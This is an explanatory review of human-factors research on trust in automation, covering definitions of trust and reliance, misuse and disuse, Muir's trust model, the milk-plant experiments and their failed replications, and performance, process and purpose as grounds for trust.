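# Trust in Automated Systems: Reliability, Misuse and Disuse

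## Automation, trust and reliance

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, which draws on psychology and engineering to study how people work with machines. Researchers ask why people let a machine do a task for them, and why they sometimes refuse a machine that would do it well. Relying on a machine too much or too little can have serious consequences. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. To explain such behaviour, researchers borrowed the idea of trust from the study of relations between people. The explanation works only if it separates what the machine can do, how a person feels about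 it, and what the person then does with it. Everyday talk about "trusting" a machine does not usually distinguish them.

### What automation does, and what it leaves to people

Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Other definitions start from the human side. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes one under which a device counts as automation if it performs, partly or fully, a function that a human operator used to perform or conceivably could. In practice the two definitions cover mostly the same machines, but Lee and See's has the advantage of listing the jobs a machine can take over. Their list resembles the four types of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): acquiring information, analysing it, selecting decisions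 and carrying out actions.

An airliner's autopilot system does all four. Sensors measure altitude, speed and heading. A computer calculates from these that the aircraft, at its present rate of climb, will overshoot the altitude air traffic control has assigned. The computer then selects a gentler climb, and motors move the control surfaces to produce it. A manufacturer could also automate only the first two functions, with a device that warns of the overshoot and leaves the pilot to decide what to do and do it by hand.

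What operators can learn about an automated system depends partly on whether it only presents information or also carries out actions. Lee and See point out that a pilot can compare a warning display with the raw readings without relying on it. But an operator can observe automation that carries out actions only after switching it on, so a pilot who always flies by hand never finds out how the autopilot would have flown.

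When a machine both decides and acts, the operator becomes a supervisor. A pilot, for example, sets the target altitude, hands over control, watches, and steps in if something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. Bainbridge (1983) described it in process plants, where normal running and shut-down may be automatic while people handle start-up and abnormal conditions. Bainbridge found it ironic that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet expect the same operator to take over when conditions become abnormal. If supervisors checked everything the machine did, there would be little reason to have it, so they have to decide how much checking is enough.

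One obvious guide to how much to trust automation is its reliability, meaning how often it does its task correctly under stated conditions. Experimenters often fix this in advance. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, set the automation in a simulated flying task to an accuracy of either 70 or 90 per cent. Reliability can change with conditions. An autopilot with an excellent record in calm air may be unable to cope with severe icing, and bad weather or poor maintenance can degrade a system that tested well. An operator's trust should therefore match the automation's capability, meaning what it can do in the situation at hand, more than any average score.

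### Lee and See's definition of trust

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable.

In Lee and See's definition, the agent can be any person or machine that acts on the world on someone's behalf. Because the definition refers to a person's goals, trust is specific to a task. A pilot can trust an autopilot to hold a heading but not to land in a strong crosswind. Lee and See add that the question of trust arises only when the person depends on the agent for something.

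Trust involves uncertainty because an agent that is sure to succeed needs no trust. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) also make this point in *Trust Us*. In Lee and See's account, trust is useful when a system is too complex for the operator to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation. Trust also involves vulnerability, meaning that the person stands to lose something if the agent fails. One reason to be a little careful with laboratory findings about trust is that a volunteer at a desktop simulator risks only some points, while a pilot risks the aircraft.

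Researchers disagree most about the word "attitude". Lee and See took it from a framework by the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which attitudes rest on beliefs, intentions depend on attitudes, and behaviour results from intentions.

1. **Belief.** The pilot has read the manual, listened to colleagues and watched the autopilot level off correctly on many flights, and so believes that it levels off accurately. (Such beliefs may concern what the system does, how it works or why its designers built it.)
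2. **Attitude.** On the strength of these beliefs the pilot comes to feel at ease, or uneasy, about letting the autopilot fly. Lee and See call an attitude an "affective evaluation of beliefs": it includes a feeling as well as a judgement. Trust belongs here.
3. **Intention.** The pilot plans to let the autopilot fly the climb. Other things besides trust go into the plan, among them workload, perceived risk, the effort of setting the system up, and self-confidence, which is the pilot's confidence in flying the climb by hand.
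4. **Behaviour.** The pilot engages the autopilot and leaves it on. Lack of time or a mistake in the settings can still come between the plan and the act. Reliance belongs here.

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do the task or following its advice. A researcher might measure reliance on an autopilot as the share of time the system is on. For a system that gives advice, the natural measure is whether the user accepts each piece of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) accordingly distinguishes trust, which is a user's broad impression of a system, from reliance, which appears case by case. Lee and See describe reliance as either on or off, though they admit that it usually comes in degrees. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls the behaviour "dependence" and reserves "reliance" for taking an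 alarm's silence to mean that all is well.

### Attitude or willingness?

The best-known rival definition comes from the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who wrote in 1995 about trust inside organisations. They defined it as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something important, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. When Lee and See wrote, this was the most widely accepted definition of trust in any field.

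Willingness is an intention, which comes one step after an attitude in the chain. Wisniewski and colleagues show the difference with a driver who claims to trust the car's navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on the usual road. By Lee and See's definition, the driver may well be telling the truth, since the attitude was favourable but other considerations outweighed it. By Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, the driver did not trust the system on that trip, despite claiming to.

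Wisniewski and colleagues think that the two sides agree about the process and differ only over which part of it to call trust. They rename Lee and See's attitude "perceived trustworthiness". A person weighs this against "perceived risk", meaning the gains and losses they expect without the system's help, and then decides whether to trust. This clears up a lot of confusion, but the new term does not quite match the old one. Lee and See hold that an attitude includes feeling, while "perceived trustworthiness" sounds more like a belief. A pilot may know the autopilot's excellent record and still feel uneasy about it, and the new term leaves no obvious place for that unease.

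How researchers define trust affects what they need to measure. Asking people how much they trust a system measures their attitude, as Wisniewski and colleagues note. A record of what people chose measures their intention at best, and only if nothing outside interfered. Two teams can therefore both report a result about "trust" after measuring different things. Researchers can address this by measuring several links of the chain at once. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of the step-by-step reasoning that AI systems offer in support of their answers, asked participants to flag errors in the reasoning and, separately, to report their trust.

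The definition of appropriate trust also affects how one diagnoses a bad decision. Suppose a driver judges an outdated navigation system accurately but underestimates their own sense of direction, follows the system, and arrives late. Wisniewski and colleagues would count this as inappropriate trust. Lee and See would say that the driver's trust matched the system's capabilities, but that the driver had too little self-confidence. On their account, more information about the navigation system would not help this driver, which seems right.

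The main argument for defining trust as an attitude is that other definitions make its effect on reliance harder to test. Lee and See argue that if trust is defined as an intention or a behaviour, its effect becomes mixed up with the effects of workload, self-confidence and the operator's awareness of the situation. Some authors define trust as the outcome of actions that put a person at risk. The field's main hypothesis, that trust influences reliance, then comes close to being true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

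### Three cases where trust and reliance separate

A pilot who trusts the autopilot and wants to use it may still fly by hand if there are two seconds to react and entering the new altitude takes five. The pilot's belief, attitude and intention all favour the automation, but there is too little time to act on them. Someone who saw only the log of button presses would take this for distrust and might try to fix it by praising the autopilot, when the pilot needed a quicker way to engage it. Lee and See report a more drastic proposal, which is to give automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. In a similar case, setting up the system takes more effort than it saves, so the pilot never forms the intention to use it.

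Suppose a pilot distrusts the autopilot, but the airline orders crews to use it throughout the cruise. The pilot's logged reliance is complete, even though trust is low and the pilot only intends to obey the order. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman would not call this trust, because they define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable that rests on an expectation that the other party will perform. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and colleagues (2017) propose that other factors can affect dependence through trust only if the operator faces a salient choice and runs some risk. Here, the order removes the choice. The pilot's distrust may still affect how they use the system, for example by keeping a hand near the controls and watching every instrument, but a measure that only records whether the autopilot is on would miss this.

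In the remaining case, a pilot with only moderate trust in the autopilot engages it because flying manually has become too hard. The pilot is already dealing with bad weather ahead, a busy radio and the fuel, so the autopilot doesn't have to be very good to be better than flying by hand as well.

Task difficulty seems to affect people's use of automation only when the difficulty is large enough for them to feel it. Patton ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. In a simulated warehouse, making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a task of detecting hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. The last experiment separated objective difficulty from how hard the task felt, and both perceived workload and the gap between trust and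 self-confidence influenced use.

Ranes and colleagues studied 17 US Army aviators, who each completed four trials of about five minutes. In each trial, they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications at once, and they could delegate any of these tasks to the automation. They filled in a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust automation before the trials and another about this particular system after each one. Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, but the type of task predicted whether they delegated it. They delegated resource management in 59 of the 68 trials, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept the software's prompts to switch automation on when their workload was high.

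Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, and the aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, so there was little change in use for trust to explain. However, Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and also found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied reliability, higher reliability raised ratings of trust twice as fast as it raised dependence. But the correlation compares people with one another. If one pilot trusts everything a little more than another does, and both use the autopilot equally, the correlation across people will be weak even if each pilot switches it off whenever their own trust drops.

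If the chain is right, trust should predict the intention to rely on a system better than it predicts actual reliance. There is a hint of this in research on current AI systems. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about the use of generative AI, McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item trust scale whose scores predicted people's intention to rely. Actual reliance can run contrary to trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study that used interviews and think-aloud sessions, found that students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more. The students rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge, but social barriers kept them from turning to the experts. Although nobody had ordered them to use AI, they relied on it because it was easier to approach.

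### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) sorts the ways people deal with automation into four categories, which are the standard vocabulary for describing when reliance is a mistake.

*Use* is the operator's voluntary activation or disengagement of automation. It therefore includes switching an autopilot off as well as on. A strict reading of "voluntary" would exclude cases where a pilot is ordered to do either.

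*Misuse* is overreliance, which means relying on automation when one should not. It can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions, as with the A320 crew. Lee and See use the word slightly differently, for the failures that occur when people unknowingly violate the assumptions on which the automation depends. A crew that stops watching the autopilot for an hour and lands safely has misused it in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but not in Lee and See's, because no failure occurred. The older sense is more useful to anyone interested in safety because it includes overreliance that happens to cause no failure.

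*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation that would help. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. A pilot who has heard many false alarms from a warning system may start to ignore it or turn it off.

Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit *abuse* when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then tends to consist of whatever the engineers did not automate. Parasuraman and Riley discuss a policy of refusing manual control in bad weather, which contributed to a collision between transit trains. Abuse can also lead to misuse and disuse. Pilots are more likely to become inattentive if the designer leaves them nothing to do except watch, and they have a reason to ignore a warning that is set to go off at the slightest sign of trouble.

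Lee and See linked misuse and disuse to trust, and their scheme has become standard. Trust that exceeds the system's capability, called overtrust, leads to misuse, while trust that falls short of it, called distrust, leads to disuse. When trust matches capability, it is calibrated, and the operator tends to use the system appropriately. A pilot who wrongly thinks the autopilot can handle certain icing will leave it on too long, while one who underestimates the autopilot will fly by hand and get tired unnecessarily.

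The scheme describes a tendency, so one cannot safely infer an operator's attitude from their behaviour. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists three errors: operators may not recognise that they have both an automatic and a manual option, may misjudge how well one or the other would serve them, or may knowingly pick the worse one. Trust enters most directly into the misjudgements, but even there an operator can be right about the machine and wrong about their own skill. A crew can therefore misuse an autopilot without overtrusting it.

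Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They expect trust to influence reliance most when the automation is complex and imperfect and the situation keeps changing, because the operator cannot weigh every option and must decide partly by feeling. They expect it to matter much less when the machine is simple, the procedure is clear and there is time to check.

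## From trust between people to trust in machines

According to Lee and See, the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued from 1975 onwards that if trust governs how people rely on one another, it may also govern how they rely on automation. This left open what trust in a machine would consist of and how it would grow. Bonnie Muir tried to explain both in papers from 1987 and 1994 by combining two theories of trust between people. Later experiments contradicted her account of how trust grows, but their results conflict on what should replace it.

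### Two theories of trust between people

The sociologist Bernard Barber (1983) treated trust as a set of expectations that people have of the world and of one another. The most general is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. A patient about to have an operation assumes that anaesthetics will work on the human body as they always have, and that the hospital staff will behave decently. The patient also expects technical competence, meaning that the surgeon knows how to operate and will do it well. The third expectation is fiduciary responsibility, the duty in some relationships to put another person's interests before one's own. A surgeon who recommends an unnecessary operation for the sake of the fee fails in this duty, even if the operation is done skilfully.

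Someone who doubts a surgeon's competence can ask how earlier operations turned out, but the answer would be little help to someone who suspects the surgeon's motives.

John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna (1985) proposed a theory of how trust grows in close relationships. Early on, partners can judge each other only by behaviour. If one of them always turns up on time, the other learns to expect it, which is *predictability*. As they get to know each other and take some risks together, they start to draw conclusions about character. One partner now thinks of the other as honest or considerate, and trusts the person more than any particular action. Rempel and colleagues called this *dependability*. Eventually the couple face something without precedent, such as a serious illness, and neither can tell from past behaviour how the other will respond. They then need *faith*, an emotional security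 that allows people "to go beyond the available evidence". Faith comes last in this theory because it builds on predictability and dependability.

### Muir's grid

Barber's theory describes what people expect, while the theory of Rempel and colleagues describes their grounds for expecting it at different stages of a relationship. Muir could therefore combine the two in a grid, with Barber's expectations as the rows and the stages as the columns. Each cell describes a belief that a person may hold about another person or a machine. Muir worded these beliefs in general terms, for instance that someone or something "has a dependable nature". For a pump that feeds raw milk from a vat to a heater, the cells might read as follows.

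| | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persistence** | Milk has flowed whenever the pump has turned | Milk and motors obey physical laws | Those laws will still hold next year |
| **Technical competence** | The pump has delivered the flow the operator asked for | It is a good pump | It will cope with conditions it has never met |
| **Fiduciary responsibility** | The pump has kept the vat at a safe level | Its designers built it to protect the plant | It will go on protecting the plant, even in an emergency |

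From left to right along a row, the operator's expectations go further beyond what the pump has actually done. An operator who has watched the pump hit its target flow a hundred times has good evidence for the left-hand cell about competence. Calling it a good pump generalises from those hundred occasions to the machine as a whole. An operator who expects it to cope with its first blocked pipe is predicting its behaviour in a situation that those occasions did not include.

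The theories needed some adjustment to fit machines. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a 2020 thesis by Jieun Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See), describes how Muir adapted them. Muir divided competence into the levels of behaviour that the engineer Jens Rasmussen had distinguished: practised skill, following rules, and reasoning from knowledge when no rule applies. Muir redefined dependability as the extent to which operators can rely on the whole machine's capability, whatever they think of its individual parts.

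Faith and responsibility were harder to apply to machines, because a pump has no motives in the ordinary sense and it is doubtful that it can owe anyone a duty. Muir therefore looked to the software, which defines the machine's goals and directs its behaviour. Operators have more faith in a machine if they find it predictable and dependable and think its software is appropriate and flexible. Muir went further in the row for persistence, where the entries on the moral order describe both humans and computers as acting "decently".

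Comparing Muir's terms with an engineer's list gives some idea of how much the analogy with people contributed. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) returns to seven attributes from one of his early papers: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, explication of intent (telling the user what the machine will do next), familiarity, and the user's dependence on the machine. He finds a fairly close match for most of the terms Muir used in her experiments. For example, competence is almost a synonym for robustness, and predictability is similar to understandability. But faith and responsibility, the two terms that depend most on the comparison with people, have no single equivalent on his list. In his view, familiarity and knowledge of the machine's intent help produce faith, while familiarity and dependence help produce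 a sense of responsibility.

Muir predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in the same order as trust in a partner, based first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. This order seems plausible because a new operator can observe only what the machine does, needs many observations before generalising about it, and should be willing to go beyond the evidence only after that.

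### The milk plant experiments

Muir and Neville Moray tested the model in two experiments on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, which they reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996). Lee, who later rebuilt the simulation, says the participants were six male students with a background in engineering.

The operators had to pasteurise as much milk as they could. A pump moved raw milk from the main vat through a heater to a valve, which sorted it by temperature. In Lee's version of the plant, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went to the output vat, hotter milk burned and went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the main vat. Operators controlled the heater by hand. They could either type in target flow rates for the pump or switch to an automatic mode that matched the pump's rate to the milk coming in.

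The plant had nine versions, which combined three kinds of pump control with three kinds of display. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, missed it by a constant error, or missed it by a variable error. Its display was accurate, wrong by a constant error, or wrong by a variable error. After using the pump, operators rated it on scales for competence, responsibility, predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust.

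Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Perceived responsibility also contributed, but the two ratings were so closely correlated that it is hard to say how much each added.

Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's overall performance. Muir's column for dependability suggests a good reason for this, though it would be irrational if trust were only a forecast of how much milk the plant would produce. When a pump misses its target, even harmlessly, the operator gets some evidence of how dependable it is, and the next error may matter more.

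Other results suggest that the operators were judging the pump itself as well as its output. Variable errors reduced trust more than constant ones, and Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that this was true even when the constant errors were large. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers a tenth too much by asking for less, but cannot do the same for an error that keeps changing. Distrust of one function of the pump also spread to its other function, but not to an independent component of the same plant, which suggests that the operators had not simply become suspicious of machines.

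Operators in Muir and Moray's study used the automation when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they did not. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

Muir and Moray compared the operators' ratings at different stages of experience to see whether predictability, dependability or faith best predicted overall trust. Faith was the best predictor early on, later dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had predicted.

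One explanation, in hindsight, is that someone new to a pump has no record of its performance to judge it by, and can only rely on faith. As they use it, they build up that record and need faith less. Romantic partners may observe each other for a long time before they risk much, but the students had to run the plant from the start.

However, faith "predicted" trust only in the sense that operators who rated faith highly also tended to rate trust highly. That compares people with one another, while Muir's theory concerns changes within one person. With six operators, one or two unusual answers could also decide which rating best predicted trust. The result still became influential, and both orders now appear in the literature. Lewis and colleagues describe trust as moving from predictability to dependability to faith, then add that Muir and Moray found faith to be the better predictor early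 on.

### Replications in Tsukuba

Lee and colleagues set out to repeat the experiment at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. In *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, which announced the plan, they predicted the order Muir and Moray had found, with faith first, rather than the one Muir had originally expected.

Twelve male students took part in the first replication. They trained for an average of about ten sessions and then ran all nine versions of the plant, four times each. Three let the main vat run empty, which shut the plant down, so Lee analysed the data from the remaining nine. For a second replication, Lee recruited twelve engineering undergraduates, six women and six men, to match the background of the original participants more closely. They ran each version only once, and Lee analysed the data from ten of the students.

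Lee used regressions to measure how much of the difference in overall trust between operators each rating could explain. In the results below, 1 would mean all of the difference and 0 none of it. (The slightly negative figure also amounts to none.)

| When operators gave the ratings | Male students: predictability | Male students: dependability | Male students: faith | Engineering students: predictability | Engineering students: dependability | Engineering students: faith |
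|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| After running the faultless plant | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Dependability was the best predictor of trust at the start in both groups, and it remained so throughout among the male students. Among the engineering students, faith predicted trust better at the end of training, but dependability was again the best predictor by a wide margin in the faultless plant. Neither group showed the order Muir had predicted or the one Muir and Moray had reported. Lee and colleagues published the replication with male students in *Ergonomics* in 2021. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas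 of replication studies, records it as a failed replication.

Dependability's lead is less certain than the figures suggest. Among the male students, ratings of predictability and dependability were so strongly correlated at two of the four points that a regression could not reliably separate their effects. When Lee left dependability out at those points, predictability and faith together explained 84 per cent of the variation in trust after the first training session and 76 per cent in the faultless plant.

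The wording of the questions is a bigger worry. To measure dependability, Lee asked "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" To measure overall trust, he asked "To what extent do you trust the pump?" The questions about predictability and faith were clearly narrower, asking about the pump's behaviour from moment to moment and whether it would cope with other states of the system in future. Since the dependability and trust questions mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, we should expect dependability to predict trust well. Rempel and colleagues wrote, in a passage Lee quotes, that dependability probably captures the more common understanding of trust. The replications may therefore reflect what people mean by "trust" more than how their trust develops. But Lee adapted the questions from Muir and Moray's, so the wording cannot easily explain why operators in the original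 study gave a different result.

Lee also tested the model on automated driving. Fifty-six drivers aged 19 to 75, none of whom had tried automated driving before, used a partially automated car in a simulator and rated it six times. Half received detailed information about when the system might hand back control, and the other half received less. Dependability was usually the best predictor of trust, although faith predicted it better after the practice drive among drivers with less information. The thesis prints the same question for dependability and for faith in this experiment. This is probably a misprint, but if the drivers did answer the same question twice, comparing the two ratings is meaningless.

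The replications also differed from Muir and Moray's findings on competence. Responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine plants among the male students, and in most of the plants among the engineering students. In the questions, competence meant, in part, delivering the flow rate that the operator requested, and responsibility meant doing the pump's job in the plant, including keeping up the volume of milk in the system.

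Lee suggests that the difference came from how the students used the pump. Competence was the better predictor of trust for the three male students who ran it only by hand, while responsibility was the better predictor for the three who used only the automatic mode. Someone who never requests a flow rate has little reason to care how accurately the pump delivers one, and will care more about the level in the vat. These groups are tiny, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that an operator's basis for trust depends on what they need from the machine.

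Both replications reproduced the original finding that a display with variable errors lowered overall trust compared with an accurate one. The link between trust and use was weaker than in the original study. Trust correlated moderately with time in the automatic mode among the male students (0.31), but only at 0.09 among the engineering students.

### Why the results differ

Chance is a plausible explanation. Lee had calculated that ten participants would give a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting the early link between faith and trust that Muir and Moray had reported, but only nine were left after the exclusions. The bigger problem is probably that the original effect came from only six people. The true effect may be much weaker, in which case a calculation based on the reported size would underestimate how many participants were needed. Still, chance alone does not easily explain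 why dependability came first by a wide margin at the start of both replications.

Lee suggests culture as another possible explanation, since Muir and Moray worked in Canada. The thesis cites Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), who found that trust among Japanese people was lower than among Americans and depended more on networks of committed relationships. This could well affect how much the students trusted the pump, but it is less clear why it should affect which of their other ratings correlated with that trust.

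Lee prefers the explanation that people have changed. Muir ran the original experiments in the 1980s, when most people had little contact with automation, whereas the students in Tsukuba had grown up with it. Perhaps people who are used to automatic machines no longer need a leap of faith to start using a new one, and ask straight away whether they can count on it. How much the operators used automation seems to support this. Muir and Moray's operators kept the pump in automatic mode about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for the male students in the first replication.

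However, the engineering students in the second replication used the automatic mode only about 27 per cent of the time. They came from the same university and generation as the male students, so familiarity with machines cannot account for the gap between the two groups. These experiments also cannot separate the effects of familiarity and culture, because the country and the decade changed together. Repeating the experiment in Canada today would help to separate them. The match in academic background makes it unlikely that the original result depended on using engineers.

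The experiments themselves also differed, and I would not put too much weight on a cultural or historical explanation until someone has removed those differences.

Muir and Moray paid a bonus and Lee did not, so the students in Tsukuba were less vulnerable if the pump performed badly. Lee also set the pump's default rate at 20 litres a second, although a diagram in the original paper shows 80. The constant fault of 10 per cent in the replications therefore came to 2 litres a second rather than 8. Some students in the first replication never noticed the fault, so it could hardly have changed the grounds on which they trusted the pump. Even those who did notice could not tell an error in the control from an error in the display.

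### Stages or kinds of evidence

Lee and See avoid the dispute over order by treating performance, process and purpose, which correspond to predictability, dependability and faith, as types of information about the automation rather than as stages. Each type can help a person trust the automation appropriately, and the order in which they matter can depend on what the person learns first. A student who is new to a pump knows what it is for but has never seen it work, so something like faith may come first. An engineer who takes over an old plant with ten years of records can start from predictability.

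The drivers in Lee's simulator fit this view better than they fit any fixed sequence. They first rated the car after reading the instructions but before seeing it do anything, and dependability already predicted their trust best. They cannot have inferred dependability from a long series of predictable acts, as Muir's theory would require. What they had read also seems to have mattered. Among drivers given detailed information, predictability helped explain this initial trust along with dependability and faith, but among those given less, it added nothing to the other two.

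Lee and See's view is compatible with almost any order, so neither the original result nor the replications can be evidence against it. To test it, researchers would have to control what operators know at each point. Before either group used the pump, they could give one group its past flow records and the other an explanation of what its designers built it to do. If Lee and See are right, ratings of predictability should predict trust better in the group with the records, and ratings of faith should do so in the group with the explanation.

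## Performance, process and purpose as grounds for trust

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people's trust in automation rests on its performance, its process and its purpose. Lee and See later defined these grounds more fully, as kinds of information about how well the automation can achieve the operator's goals. Two operators may trust the same machine equally but on different grounds, so bad news that alarms one may not trouble the other.

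### What each ground covers

*Performance* concerns what the automation does. It includes past and present reliability, predictability and ability, so an operator can find evidence of it in a logbook, in test results or by watching the automation work.

*Process* concerns how the automation works. Lee and See define it as the degree to which the algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Operators can find evidence of this in a manual, a training course or a display of what the sensors detect. Without these, they must infer it from the machine's behaviour. An operator whose trust is based on process trusts the machine itself more than any particular thing it has done.

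*Purpose* concerns why the automation was made. Lee and See define it as the degree to which people are using the automation within its designers' intent. Operators usually have to learn that intent from a manual, a briefing or an advertisement. According to Lee and See, a written description of what the automation was for gave operators in Muir and Moray's milk plant high initial trust based on purpose.

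The three grounds can justify different levels of trust in the same machine. Suppose a driver commutes by motorway in a car with a lane-keeping system, which steers to keep the car between the lines. In a year of commuting, the car has never drifted. The system uses a camera to detect painted lines, but this morning it is raining, and a road crew has painted temporary lines over old ones that still show through. The driver also wants to answer messages, although the manufacturer built the system to help a driver who is watching the road.

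The system's performance justifies a lot of trust. Its process justifies very little this morning, because the camera may follow the wrong line through the road works. Its purpose also justifies little, because the driver is about to answer messages while relying on it, which the designers did not intend. Beyond the road works, the lines are clear again and the method suits the road, but answering messages is still outside the designers' intent. If the driver put the phone away in the middle of the road works, they would be using the system as intended, but the lines would be no easier to read.

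When lane markings are confusing, the driver should give a lane-keeping system's past performance the least weight, because a year of driving on clearly marked roads is poor evidence of how the system handles confusing markings. The driver's judgment about the system's purpose matters because the designers counted on an attentive driver to catch its mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that operators distinguish the grounds. Lee and Moray had people rate their trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant on a separate scale for each of the three grounds. Lee and See report that changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most. This makes sense if people treat a fault as information about what is happening inside the machine. But ratings from some of Lee's students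 overlapped, which showed that people do not always distinguish the grounds.

### Counterparts in trust between people

The three grounds resemble the factors that make a colleague trustworthy in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). *Ability* is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. Colleagues may trust an engineer's calculations without trusting them to call an important customer. *Integrity* is the perception that someone follows principles the trusting person finds acceptable. A manager who seeks profit at all costs follows a principle, but has integrity in this sense only to people who accept that principle. *Benevolence* is how much someone seems to want to do the trusting person good for reasons other than their own profit.

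Mayer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an employee choosing a mentor. If the employee confides a mistake, a skilled and honest mentor who feels no attachment to the employee might use it in whatever way most helps the company. A well-meaning mentor who does not know how the organisation works could harm the employee's career. A lack of any one factor can therefore undermine trust, although Mayer and colleagues do not say how low each can go before it does.

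Lee and See match ability with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose. The match between integrity and process is the least obvious, but a principle governs a person's conduct across many situations much as an algorithm governs a machine's. Both can be judged by whether they are good to follow, which for an algorithm means whether it suits the task.

Lee and See fit fourteen accounts of trust into this scheme. The table shows four of them: Mayer and colleagues on organisations, Rempel and colleagues on close relationships, Barber on society, and Shoshana Zuboff on workplaces that were introducing computers.

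| Ground | Question | Organisations | Close relationships | Society | Computerised workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | What does it do? | Ability | Reliability (predictability) | Technical competence | Trial-and-error experience |
| **Process** | How does it work? | Integrity | Dependability | Persistence | Understanding |
| **Purpose** | Why was it made? | Benevolence | Faith | Fiduciary responsibility | Leap of faith |

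Lee and See's three grounds greatly simplify Muir's grid, which had nine cells. One of the cells they drop describes a pump that has always kept the vat at a safe level, a record of performance that is also some evidence of what the pump is for. Lee and See can still account for such cases, but only as inferences from one ground to another.

The line between performance and process is blurred. Lee and See include predictability in their definition of performance, but when they classify earlier theories, they put one author's "predictability" under process. They also count reliability, as the management scholar Aneil Mishra describes it, as performance. Mayer and colleagues think a lack of reliability in Mishra's sense would damage perceived integrity, which would place reliability under process. The confusion is understandable, because consistent actions are both a record of performance and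 a clue to the process that produced them. A researcher who asks operators only whether a system is predictable therefore cannot tell whether their answers reflect performance or process.

Zuboff based her account on fieldwork. Management Today's review of her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), lists eight American-run workplaces, including three pulp mills. Lee and See report that operators there first trusted the new technology through trial and error, then through understanding how it worked, and finally through faith, the same order that Rempel and colleagues proposed for couples. Not everyone completed the sequence. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, some mill workers became dependent on a computer they did not trust, while others learned to rely on it completely.

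*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) shows what can happen when a user cannot see how a system works. It describes a data analyst at a bank who had little or no trust in the system that supplied most of her information. The system sometimes mangled or lost her data, but even when it ran smoothly she doubted that it was doing all the calculations properly. She kept parallel records and often repeated the calculations by hand, so a report took almost twice as long as it should have. As she put it, "my numbers go God knows where". More weeks of smooth running might not have increased her trust much, because she could not see what the system did with her numbers.

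People who don't understand the process can also accept a system's output too readily. Zuboff points out that people find it difficult to challenge information when they don't know how a system produced it, especially if they have no independent experience to check it against. The analyst could redo the sums, but a bank manager told Zuboff that new staff had no idea of the manual procedures and so never came to understand the processes behind the system.

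### Inferences and conflicts between the grounds

Operators rarely have direct evidence on all three grounds, so they infer what is missing. Lee and See describe inferences in both directions, and the lane-keeping system can illustrate each.

- **From performance to process.** The car has stayed in its lane for a year, so the driver concludes that it has a sound way of finding the lane.
- **From process to purpose.** An alarm sounds whenever the driver lets go of the wheel, which suggests that the designers wanted the driver to stay involved.
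- **From purpose to process.** The manual describes a system for motorways, and the driver guesses that it depends on clear lines and gentle bends.
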